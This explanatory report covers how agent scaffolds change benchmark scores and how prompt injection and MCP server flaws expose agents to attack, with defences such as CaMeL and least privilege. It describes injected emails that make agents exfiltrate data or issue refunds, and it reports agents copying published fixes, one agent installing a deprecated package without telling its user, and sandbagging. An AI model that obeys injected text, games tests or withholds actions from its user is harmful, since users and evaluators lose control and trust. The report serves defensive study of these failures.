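
For example, the agents wrote tools that compared successive screens or marked routes. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 with the fixed scaffold and 100 with the full set of options. All three versions had the same limit of 2,000 actions. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of skills from that of the other additions. The agent also improved its scaffold for one game at a time, so the results don't show how useful a saved skill is for a different task.

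A model can also follow a skill without doing the task any better. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), a study of revisions to skills for coding agents, therefore checks separately whether the model's answer follows the instruction, whether the agent takes the required action and whether the finished work is correct.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

New releases of a scaffold don't necessarily raise a model's scores. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, with the same Qwen model throughout. Each release attempted 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in total. The pass rate did not improve by a statistically significant amount, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

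Releases with many new features tended to have higher pass rates but also higher costs. Changes to context management and to the code that communicates with the model were most often associated with worse results. Every specific case of deterioration that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented had passed the project's automated checks, which tested whether the code worked but not how well the agent performed.

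The study used only 50 tasks, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also stopped each attempt after ten minutes, which may have put the later releases at a disadvantage if their extra tool calls took more time. Many updates add features or security measures that a repair benchmark doesn't measure. But the result fits two other findings. Ursekar and colleagues found only small gains when they started from a good scaffold, and Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well in a year-old release of Claude Code.

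### Do stronger models absorb the scaffold's work?

Some improvements stop mattering because developers train them into the next model, which Guo and colleagues call internalization. Davidson and colleagues' 2023 list of improvements includes prompting a model to reason step by step, with a gain above 9, and teaching it to use a calculator or search engine. Current models do these things routinely, so the same techniques can't produce those gains again.

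In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that stronger models will still depend on scaffolds. A model gets only what the scaffold sends it, so even a very capable model can't respond to a failed test if it never receives the result. This is a good argument for having a scaffold but a weaker argument for an elaborate one, since a shell can return the test result. One of the paper's own examples supports a simpler scaffold. After the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

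The experiments suggest that stronger models take over only part of what a scaffold does. When GLM-5.2 rewrote the scaffolds in Evo-Bench, the weakest of the three models doing the tasks gained 15.3 points and the strongest gained 10.4. On the unfamiliar puzzle games, however, Claude Opus 4.8 started well ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra and still gained twice as many points.

Newer models are also better at building scaffolds. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive releases each of Claude Opus and GPT, from November 2025 to July 2026, and the latest release in each family improved scaffolds more than the earliest. An older model can therefore benefit from a newer one without retraining, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its scaffold.

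## How should agents be tested when the scaffold affects the result?

An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so testers need to choose a scaffold that suits their question. If the shop wants to know which of two models is better for its customer-service agent, it should run both in the same scaffold, with the same tools and limits. If it wants to predict how a finished product will perform, it should test the release that staff will use, with its built-in scaffold. Testers who want to know the most a model could do have to try several scaffolds, adapt them to the model and take the best result.

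A model's scores can differ widely between test setups, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 show. The benchmark's standard setup gives every model the same simple interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test with two settings that the company uses in its own products. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a scaffold built for these games, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against past moves and plans with it.

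| Question | Scaffold | Score of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| How does it compare with other models? | Standard setup | 13.3% |
| How does it perform with its developer's usual settings? | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| What could it do at most? | Purpose-built scaffold | 95.35% |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning level, and kept the better score. Even at the same reasoning level, a model with a 50% chance of solving a game would have a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two attempts.

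Testers searching for the maximum score also need separate tasks for tuning and scoring. The technology news site The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Even choosing among finished scaffolds inflates the result. With the chance variation that Liu and Han measured on 45 hard tasks, the highest-scoring of five equally good scaffolds would score about 4 points above their true average. Testers can remove this bias by rerunning the top scorer on new tasks.

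### Tests for dangerous abilities

Tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, are meant to measure the most a model could do. Someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the scaffold, improve it for months and ignore every failed attempt. Evaluators therefore try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They might give it better tools, a larger token budget, clearer instructions or several attempts.

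One success in a fair test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a failure may come from the scaffold. Suppose evaluators initially see a 30% chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network. A careful test would reveal this ability 90% of the time, a test in a poor scaffold would reveal it 40% of the time, and neither gives false alarms. If the model fails the careful test, the chance that it has the ability falls to

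0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 4%.

If it fails the poor test, the chance is still

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) = 20%.

Evaluators who treat the two failures alike will underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five. The puzzle games show how large the error can be. If solving them were a dangerous skill and the release limit were a score of 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been judged safe in both the standard setup and OpenAI's own.

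Evaluators cannot try every scaffold, and someone may build a better one after the release, so Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety margin. A better scaffold may also fail to help if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sandbagging among the concerns about GPT-6.2 Astra.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

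METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR mostly uses two general scaffolds of its own. One is a plain ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before every step, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action.

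Critics suspected that METR's scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, understated what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into their own products, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It used the same tasks for each pair and made only small changes to the products, such as adding messages that told the agent how many tokens it had left. Where a product did much worse than METR's scaffold, METR checked the records for technical faults. It found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. It also used a language model to search all the runs for cheating and checked the flagged ones by hand.

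METR measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the time horizon for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the specialised products showed no advantage, and GPT-5 may have done slightly worse in Codex than in Triframe.

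These percentages show how often each scaffold led, but not by how much. A result near 50% can mean two scaffolds are equally good, or the test is too noisy to separate them. METR concluded only that the choice "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models. It had found no major improvement in earlier trials with other Claude and GPT models either. METR also compared each product with a fairly strong scaffold. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

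METR checked whether the products needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising near the limit, so METR repeated the test with a budget of 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may suit Codex better, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

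The records suggest that products don't automatically do better in such tests partly because developers design them mainly for work with a person who checks in and answers questions. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering the user further help, even though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, it sometimes used most of them in a script that didn't print the answers. METR thought a few more instructions, such as not to give up early, could moderately improve the products' results.

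### CORE-Bench

Claude Code greatly raised the same model's score on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce results from scientific papers. The agent gets a paper's code and data, has to make the code run, and answers questions about the output. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and reported a score of 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then found that the model did far better in Claude Code. After checking his results, the team reported a score of 95% in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

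Changing the scaffold from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised the score by 36 points, from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading added another 17, for a total gain of 53 points. This split depends on the order of the two steps. The team corrected the grades of the Claude Code run, but the same corrections might also have raised CORE-Agent's 42%, so the gap between the scaffolds under correct grading could be smaller or larger than 36 points.

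One of the grading errors came from the way the benchmark allowed for small differences between runs. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, which in its standard form for three runs is

mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3),

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. If the code gives the same number every time, s is zero and so is the width of the interval. The grader then rejects an answer that differs only by a rounding error in the last digit. Other questions had more than one valid reading. The team accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

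Few people had reason to notice grading errors when the best agents scored around 20%, since the agents failed most tasks. As scores approach 100%, they make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Checking only the leader's failures by hand would favour the leader, so the other agents' answers need the same corrections.

The effect of Claude Code also varied between models. These scores predate the grading corrections:

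| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The older Opus 4.1 appears better than Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent but much worse in Claude Code. The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. METR's result makes the second explanation more likely for Opus 4.5, because a plain ReAct loop that wasn't tuned to the model matched Claude Code in METR's tests. But METR used different tasks, so its result doesn't settle the question.

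### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, its official scores came only from a standard setup. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, wanted to measure the model's own ability to learn, without a scaffold that people had designed for the games. In July, OpenAI objected that the setup held its models back. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, and it wrote only a sixth as many output tokens.

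OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but its argument is good for anyone predicting how the model will work in a product. The two settings contain no advice about puzzle games, and any developer can use them. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

The foundation has since adopted both approaches. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, called the "Provider Adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. The test games are not public, but the model's provider receives them during the run.

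| Reasoning level | Score, standard setup | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard setup | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

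Results from the standard setup suggest that more reasoning usually helps a great deal. With the adapter, the level of reasoning hardly affects the score, although there is little room for improvement above 96.7%. The standard setup also cost more at every reasoning level. On the games the model solved with both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% with the adapter, but that it scored 70.3% in the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, which must be an adapter score because it is so far above 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore about 2 points ahead with the adapter and about 11 behind in the standard setup. Both rankings are valid, but the adapter compares models together with their providers'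 software, while the standard setup compares how well they do with simple notes.

Comparing scores from different setups can exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for promoting GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% when the same model scored 62.7% in the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score in the standard setup was 7.8%, so the improvement in that setup was 55 points. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% would make it look like 92.

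### When tools spoil the test

An agent with web access can pass a programming test by looking up the answer. The published fix for each bug in SWE-bench is usually still online. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials. The scores no longer measured the ability to repair software, though they were not necessarily 71 points too high, because the agents would have solved some of these tasks anyway. Liu and Han discarded the runs and blocked all network traffic except the connection to the model.

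Liu and Han enforced the block in the network because an agent could have ignored an instruction not to look up the answer. Cutting the connection meant they had to leave out eight of the 500 tasks, which needed a public web service. They also had to install in advance a program that OpenCode's search tools normally download on first use. An offline test is less informative about a product whose users expect it to read current documentation. For such a product, testers can use tasks with no published answer, or allow the web and check the records for copied solutions.

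Web searches can also leak a secret test, because a model could put details of an unpublished task into a query. For this reason, ARC Prize doesn't enable web search in its own evaluations. Its testing policy also turns other tools off by default and requires the configuration files to state any exception. To guard against leaks, ARC Prize also asks model providers to agree not to retain any data from the tests, and watches for a narrowing gap between scores on public and unpublished tasks.

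A permitted tool can change what a score means. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code in a sandbox, the model built a small maze solver for one game and extended it to predict moving guards. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

### Disclose, lock or cross

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks can't be used to compare models unless testers disclose the scaffold. They say testers must also either use the same locked scaffold for every model or test each of several models with each of several scaffolds. They argue that running more benchmarks won't solve the problem, because each benchmark adds its own scaffold's effect and these effects may not cancel out.

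Disclosing the scaffold is the easiest option. It shows readers that two scores come from different conditions and lets other researchers try to repeat the test, but it doesn't correct for the difference. Naming the product is not enough, because scaffolds change often. Popular coding scaffolds release more than two versions a day, according to figures that Liu and Han cite, and Claude Code moved from release 2.1.259 to 2.1.273 during part of their study. If the product is closed, outsiders may also be unable to inspect its instructions or get the same release later.

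Locking the scaffold lets evaluators compare many models with one run each. Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the same standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest there, but it reached 55.4% in Claude Code. The locked test gives a clear ranking only for that scaffold, and it can underestimate every model tested. Any standard design also suits some models better than others. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team had assumed that models and scaffolds were mostly interchangeable, but after the CORE-Bench result it began to look for scaffolds that suit particular models.

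Crossing models with scaffolds shows how much of the variation comes from each. If B is the score, its variance splits into three parts:

Var(B) = model + scaffold + interaction.

The model part is the variance of the models' averages over all scaffolds, and the scaffold part is the variance of the scaffolds' averages over all models. The interaction is the remaining variance, which arises when a scaffold helps some models more than others. In the CORE-Bench table above, the total variance is 174 squared points. The model accounts for 55 of these (32%), the scaffold for 54 (31%) and the interaction for 64 (37%). Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 contribute nearly all the interaction, because Claude Code lowered one score and raised the other so much. Without reruns, however, chance variation also counts as interaction.

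Testing every model in every scaffold quickly becomes expensive. Seven models in three scaffolds, with two runs of 45 tasks each, require 7 × 3 × 2 × 45 = 1,890 attempts. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra alone, in two setups at six reasoning levels, cost about $358,500 in total. A cheaper compromise is to run every model once in a common scaffold and once in the scaffold its developer recommends. Seven models would then need 14 combinations, rather than the 35 needed to test them all in five scaffolds. The common scaffold allows comparison between models, and the recommended one indicates how products are likely to perform. Tests for dangerous abilities still need a separate search for the best scaffold.

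### What to report

A published score for an agent should come with this information:

- Purpose: whether the test compares models, predicts a product's performance or looks for the most a model can do. In the last case, the report should say how many scaffolds the testers tried and which tasks they used for tuning.
- Versions: the exact model, its reasoning level and the scaffold's release number, such as "mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6", along with any changes to the scaffold or its instructions.
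- Tools: every tool the agent could use, whether it could run code, and whether reasoning and notes carried over between steps.
- Network access: which sites and services the agent could reach, what enforced the limits, and how the testers checked for copied answers.
- Budgets: limits on tokens, steps, time and the length of each response, and how many attempts ended at a limit.
- Grading: which tasks the testers removed, which grades they corrected by hand, and whether they applied the same corrections to every agent.
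- Reruns: the number of runs, the score of each and an interval for any difference. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so small gaps between its scores may be due to chance. If the testers kept the best of several attempts, they should also give the average.
- Cost: tokens and money per task, including failed attempts, with the prices used and the treatment of cached input. A planned limit is no substitute for the actual cost. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but every GPT-6 Astra run in the table above cost more than $17,000.

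## How do tools expose an agent to attack?

Benchmark tasks mostly contain text that the testers chose. In daily use, an agent also reads emails, web pages and files from strangers, some of whom may want it to work against its user.

The model receives tool results and its instructions as one sequence of tokens. The scaffold can label which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches models to give the first two priority. This makes a model likely to ignore an order inside a tool result, but doesn't guarantee it. An ordinary program separates data from instructions more firmly, since it can store a customer's message without ever treating it as a command.

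Suppose a complaint to the shop ends by telling the agent to refund 500 euros on another order. The customer cannot issue refunds but the agent can, so if it obeys, the customer has in effect used the shop's permissions. This is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

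Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize their inbox. One email contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of working, the emails will compromise one agent on average.

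The theft requires three things: private data the agent can read, untrusted text that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but an email tool provides them all. Users can also create the combination by accident, for instance by connecting a web search server to an agent that already reads company files, since a search query can carry private text out. Even if the agent has no way to send data out, an attack can still cause other damage, such as deleted files or false refunds.

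The user may never notice an attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a scenario in which a fake marketing email leads an agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, and although the tool calls are in the agent's log, few people read such logs.

### How often attacks succeed

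Early benchmarks used fixed attack texts. In one, attacks succeeded 24% of the time against GPT-4 in a ReAct scaffold, and 47% with stronger wording, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). By mid-2025 these texts mostly failed against new models. Researchers then let attackers revise their texts after each failure. This raised attack success against twelve published defences from almost zero to more than 90%, as Kurakin, Karande and colleagues recount in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026).

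Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so real attackers would usually do worse. But each attack had to work within a single turn, which ruled out slower methods.

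Anthropic's figures cover newer models and show the effect of added defences. In the coding and computer-use tests, the defence is a set of probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. All the models in the table used extended reasoning.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts, no added defence | Successful attempts, with defence | Scenarios broken at least once, with defence |
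|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

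The coding attacker is an automated system that trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, far more help than a real attacker is likely to get. Even so, replacing it with a stronger version raised the success rate against the same model on the same scenarios from 9% to 57%, so a low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak. The probes stopped about four fifths of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 but only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5, so how well a filter protects one model is a poor guide to how well it protects another.

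Headlines can hide this variation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and contrasted this with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. But in coding, the stronger attacker succeeded in 91% of its attempts against the same model, and in 18% with the probes on.

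One safeguard also created a weakness. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may be because Fable 5.1 is very resistant, but the classifier may also have diverted the most aggressive attacks.

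Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested seven models on 100 scenarios with up to 320 attempts each. An attack succeeded if the model made a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in 66 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in one scenario each. The Gemini models ran without the defences Google normally places around them. The requested calls were also harmless, and a model might refuse a request to steal data more firmly than a request to log someone's blood pressure.

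Better models also make better attackers. With 150 attempts per scenario, none of the three Gemini Flash models successfully attacked Gemini 4 Argon, while Argon successfully attacked itself in 13 of the 100 scenarios. A model that resists today's attacks could therefore become vulnerable when attackers have access to a stronger model.

Attacks work better when they stay close to the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that writes a workshop announcement from planning notes. An injected line could tell it to print "HACKED", or to change only the start time, from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. On language tasks, attacks that aimed for small errors like the wrong start time succeeded 9 to 36 percentage points more often than standard attacks. Even against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained by its developers to resist prompt injection, the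 success rate rose from 3.2% to 36.7%. For the shop, a refund of 200 euros instead of 20 is probably a more realistic danger than an agent that emails the customer list to a stranger.

Vague requests also make attacks more likely to succeed. In simulated banking tasks, *AutoDojo* (2026) found that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. An injected instruction can more easily change what the agent does when the request is "Deal with this complaint" than when it is "Refund 20 euros on order ORD-1042".

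### Servers, credentials and scaffolds

An attacker can also reach the model through tool descriptions. The model reads the description of every loaded tool, including tools it never calls, so a description from one server can influence how the agent uses another server's tools. For example, a description might claim that the agent must call its tool before making any payment. The server's owner can also change a harmless description after a user has approved it.

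An attacker can take over a server that was safe when the user installed it. The attacker can then put instructions in the server's results, which enter the agent's context window, and the agent may follow them using tools from uncompromised servers. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, cites an attack success rate of 78.3% for an agent with five MCP servers, from tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Without details of the models and attacks tested, this rate is weak evidence about a typical agent.

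Attackers can exploit many weaknesses without influencing what the model reads. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks badly managed tokens and exposed secrets first among the risks of MCP. According to Dhamsania, only two of the ten categories on OWASP's list concern text that an agent reads and acts on, while the others concern matters such as credentials, permissions and identity. An attacker with a stolen login token can call the server directly, without fooling a model. Prompt injection can still help an attacker steal a password or token that the scaffold has let into the context window.

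A scaffold that searches the whole conversation for text formatted as a tool call may find some inside a customer's email and run it, even though the model never requested a call. Training the model to resist injection doesn't prevent this. The scaffold has to accept calls only from the model's own output, and keep quoted text from being read as the markers that separate speakers.

### The dispute over local MCP servers

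The host starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings. Anyone who can change those settings can therefore choose what runs on the host's machine. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (2026) calls this a critical design flaw in MCP that every developer using the official code libraries inherits.

OX Security's researchers first found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users enter the command to start their own server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the machine ran any command it received, even when no MCP server started. OX Security then ran commands on six live commercial platforms, and its work led to at least ten entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities. It also submitted a malicious test server to eleven MCP registries, and nine accepted it.

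OX Security estimates the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The download count overstates the danger because one user can account for many downloads. By the company's count, most of the 200,000 installations are not publicly accessible, so an attacker would need another way to reach those, such as prompt injection or a malicious package. OX Security sells protection against this kind of flaw, which is a reason to be cautious about its estimates but not about the commands it ran.

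Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and not a valid vulnerability, because the user must approve the settings change. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with local connections, and left securing them to developers. OX Security answered that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to find the problem. It wants the official libraries to run only commands from an approved list or a declared manifest.

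Anthropic's reply is reasonable for a programmer who installs a server on a laptop, since a local connection is meant to start a program. Among the code editors that OX Security examined, only Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user. But the reply doesn't work for a public website where a stranger types in the command and the site's owner never sees a request for approval. The website's developer is at fault in that case, but so many products had the same flaw that a safer default would probably have prevented a good part of the damage.

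Even with a safer default, developers would still have to keep outsiders away from the settings. One of the flaws OX Security listed, in a product called Upsonic, let attackers bypass a list of approved commands by passing harmful arguments to a permitted one.

### Who checks requests after July 2026?

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 version of MCP moves more security work to developers. The new version has no sessions, so a company has to check every request instead of checking a client once and trusting the rest of the connection. The server also has to identify the owner of a long task by login, because it can no longer tie the task to a connection. Servers can now supply interactive pages, so a malicious script stored in a shop's order notes could run when another user opens a page showing those notes in an AI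 application.

Kale's most specific worry is about handles, the identifiers that replaced sessions for things like shopping baskets. Unlike a session ID, a handle is in the context window, where an injected instruction could make the agent reveal it or swap it for another. Kale describes a stolen handle as a valid credential, which is true if the server has no logins or skips the recommended check that the user is allowed to open the basket.

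The argument is therefore strongest for carelessly run servers, and there are probably many. MCP doesn't require authentication by default, and Kale cites an April 2026 scan by the company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the internet. The US National Security Agency warned in May that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model. But the same July version tightened the login rules, so it didn't simply weaken the protocol.

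### Servers that nobody maintains

Agents sometimes install vulnerable servers themselves. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports on Glow Labs' research on coding sessions where an agent installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. In one case, a request for a GitHub server led to an old Anthropic example instead of the one GitHub maintains. The 98% is a share of only the sessions that involved an abandoned server, so it doesn't show how often agents choose one.

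Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst is in a server for controlling a web browser. An injected instruction can start any program on the machine, even though the user approved only browsing. The maintainers archived the code in May 2025 and won't fix it. The abandoned packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use the flaws.

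A deprecation warning may not stop an agent from installing a package. In one session, the agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Scaffold makers could block such packages, but that would protect only their own users. New training could teach models the current names, but it would be expensive. Only a fix from the packages' owners would protect people who keep using the old servers.

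### Defences and their limits

Telling a model to be careful is the easiest defence to add, but one of the weakest. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested small, older models as agents that manage computer networks. With safety instructions alone, strong attacks still caused unsafe actions 37.8% of the time. Blocking the most dangerous tool reduced this to 5%, but also took the tool away from legitimate users. A policy check outside the model, which required proof of authorisation for risky actions, prevented all unsafe actions. The attacks didn't include such proof, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker obtained it.

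Filters that look for injected text can also block legitimate work. *AutoDojo* found that on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from under 10% to zero, but also reduced the share of normal tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

A more thorough approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. In CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model sees only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as an order number. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the values against rules before every call. A line in a complaint can't add a step to the program, so it can't make the agent forward the customer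 list. It can still supply a false value, such as 200 euros instead of 20, which the program will use unless a rule blocks it.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text. The table shows results under attack for two older models.

| Defence | Llama: attacks that succeeded | Llama: tasks completed | GPT-4o mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o mini: tasks completed |
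|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 35% | 45% | 70% |
| PromptArmor | 5% | 35% | 12.5% | 75% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 25% | 5% | 32.5% |

CaMeL let the fewest attacks through but more than halved the number of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed. Some loss is hard to avoid, because many tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. A stronger model might write better programs and lose fewer tasks. As far as the comparison shows, the attacks were not tailored to either defence. Tailored attacks are a greater threat to PromptArmor because it relies on a model's judgement.

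A company can guard against bad servers by allowing only those on an approved list and pinning their versions, so that a server's owner can't quietly change the code or tool descriptions that someone reviewed. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place until someone approves an update, and an abandoned server will never get one. Servers listed in a public registry still need review, because nine of eleven registries accepted OX Security's test server.

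Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, limits the damage when other defences fail. An agent that summarises email needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. Dhamsania recommends narrow credentials that expire quickly, and notes that Microsoft uses them even for traffic inside its own network. The shop could go further and issue a credential that works for one order and can't refund more than that order's price. An attacker might still get a 20-euro refund for a lamp that arrived intact, but couldn't use the credential on the other 1,199 orders.

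## How can people limit and monitor what an agent does?

Narrow credentials protect the shop from the agent's own mistakes as well as from attackers. Many other controls do too, and the scaffold is a natural place for them because every tool call passes through it before taking effect. If the model requests a refund of 200 euros instead of 20, the scaffold can refuse the call, lower the amount, record the request or ask a staff member.

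The scaffold can check the commands a model requests, but a command may not show everything that will happen when it runs. For example, `python tidy_up.py` reveals little about what the program will do. Once the program starts, it interacts directly with the operating system, so limits on it have to be enforced there or on the network.

### Tools, files and networks

The simplest control is to leave a tool out. An agent without a refund tool can't call one, even if it reads a complaint that contains instructions to issue a refund. But if the agent has a shell and a password for the payment service, it can send the refund request without the tool. Leaving out a tool reliably prevents an action only if the remaining tools are too narrow to perform it.

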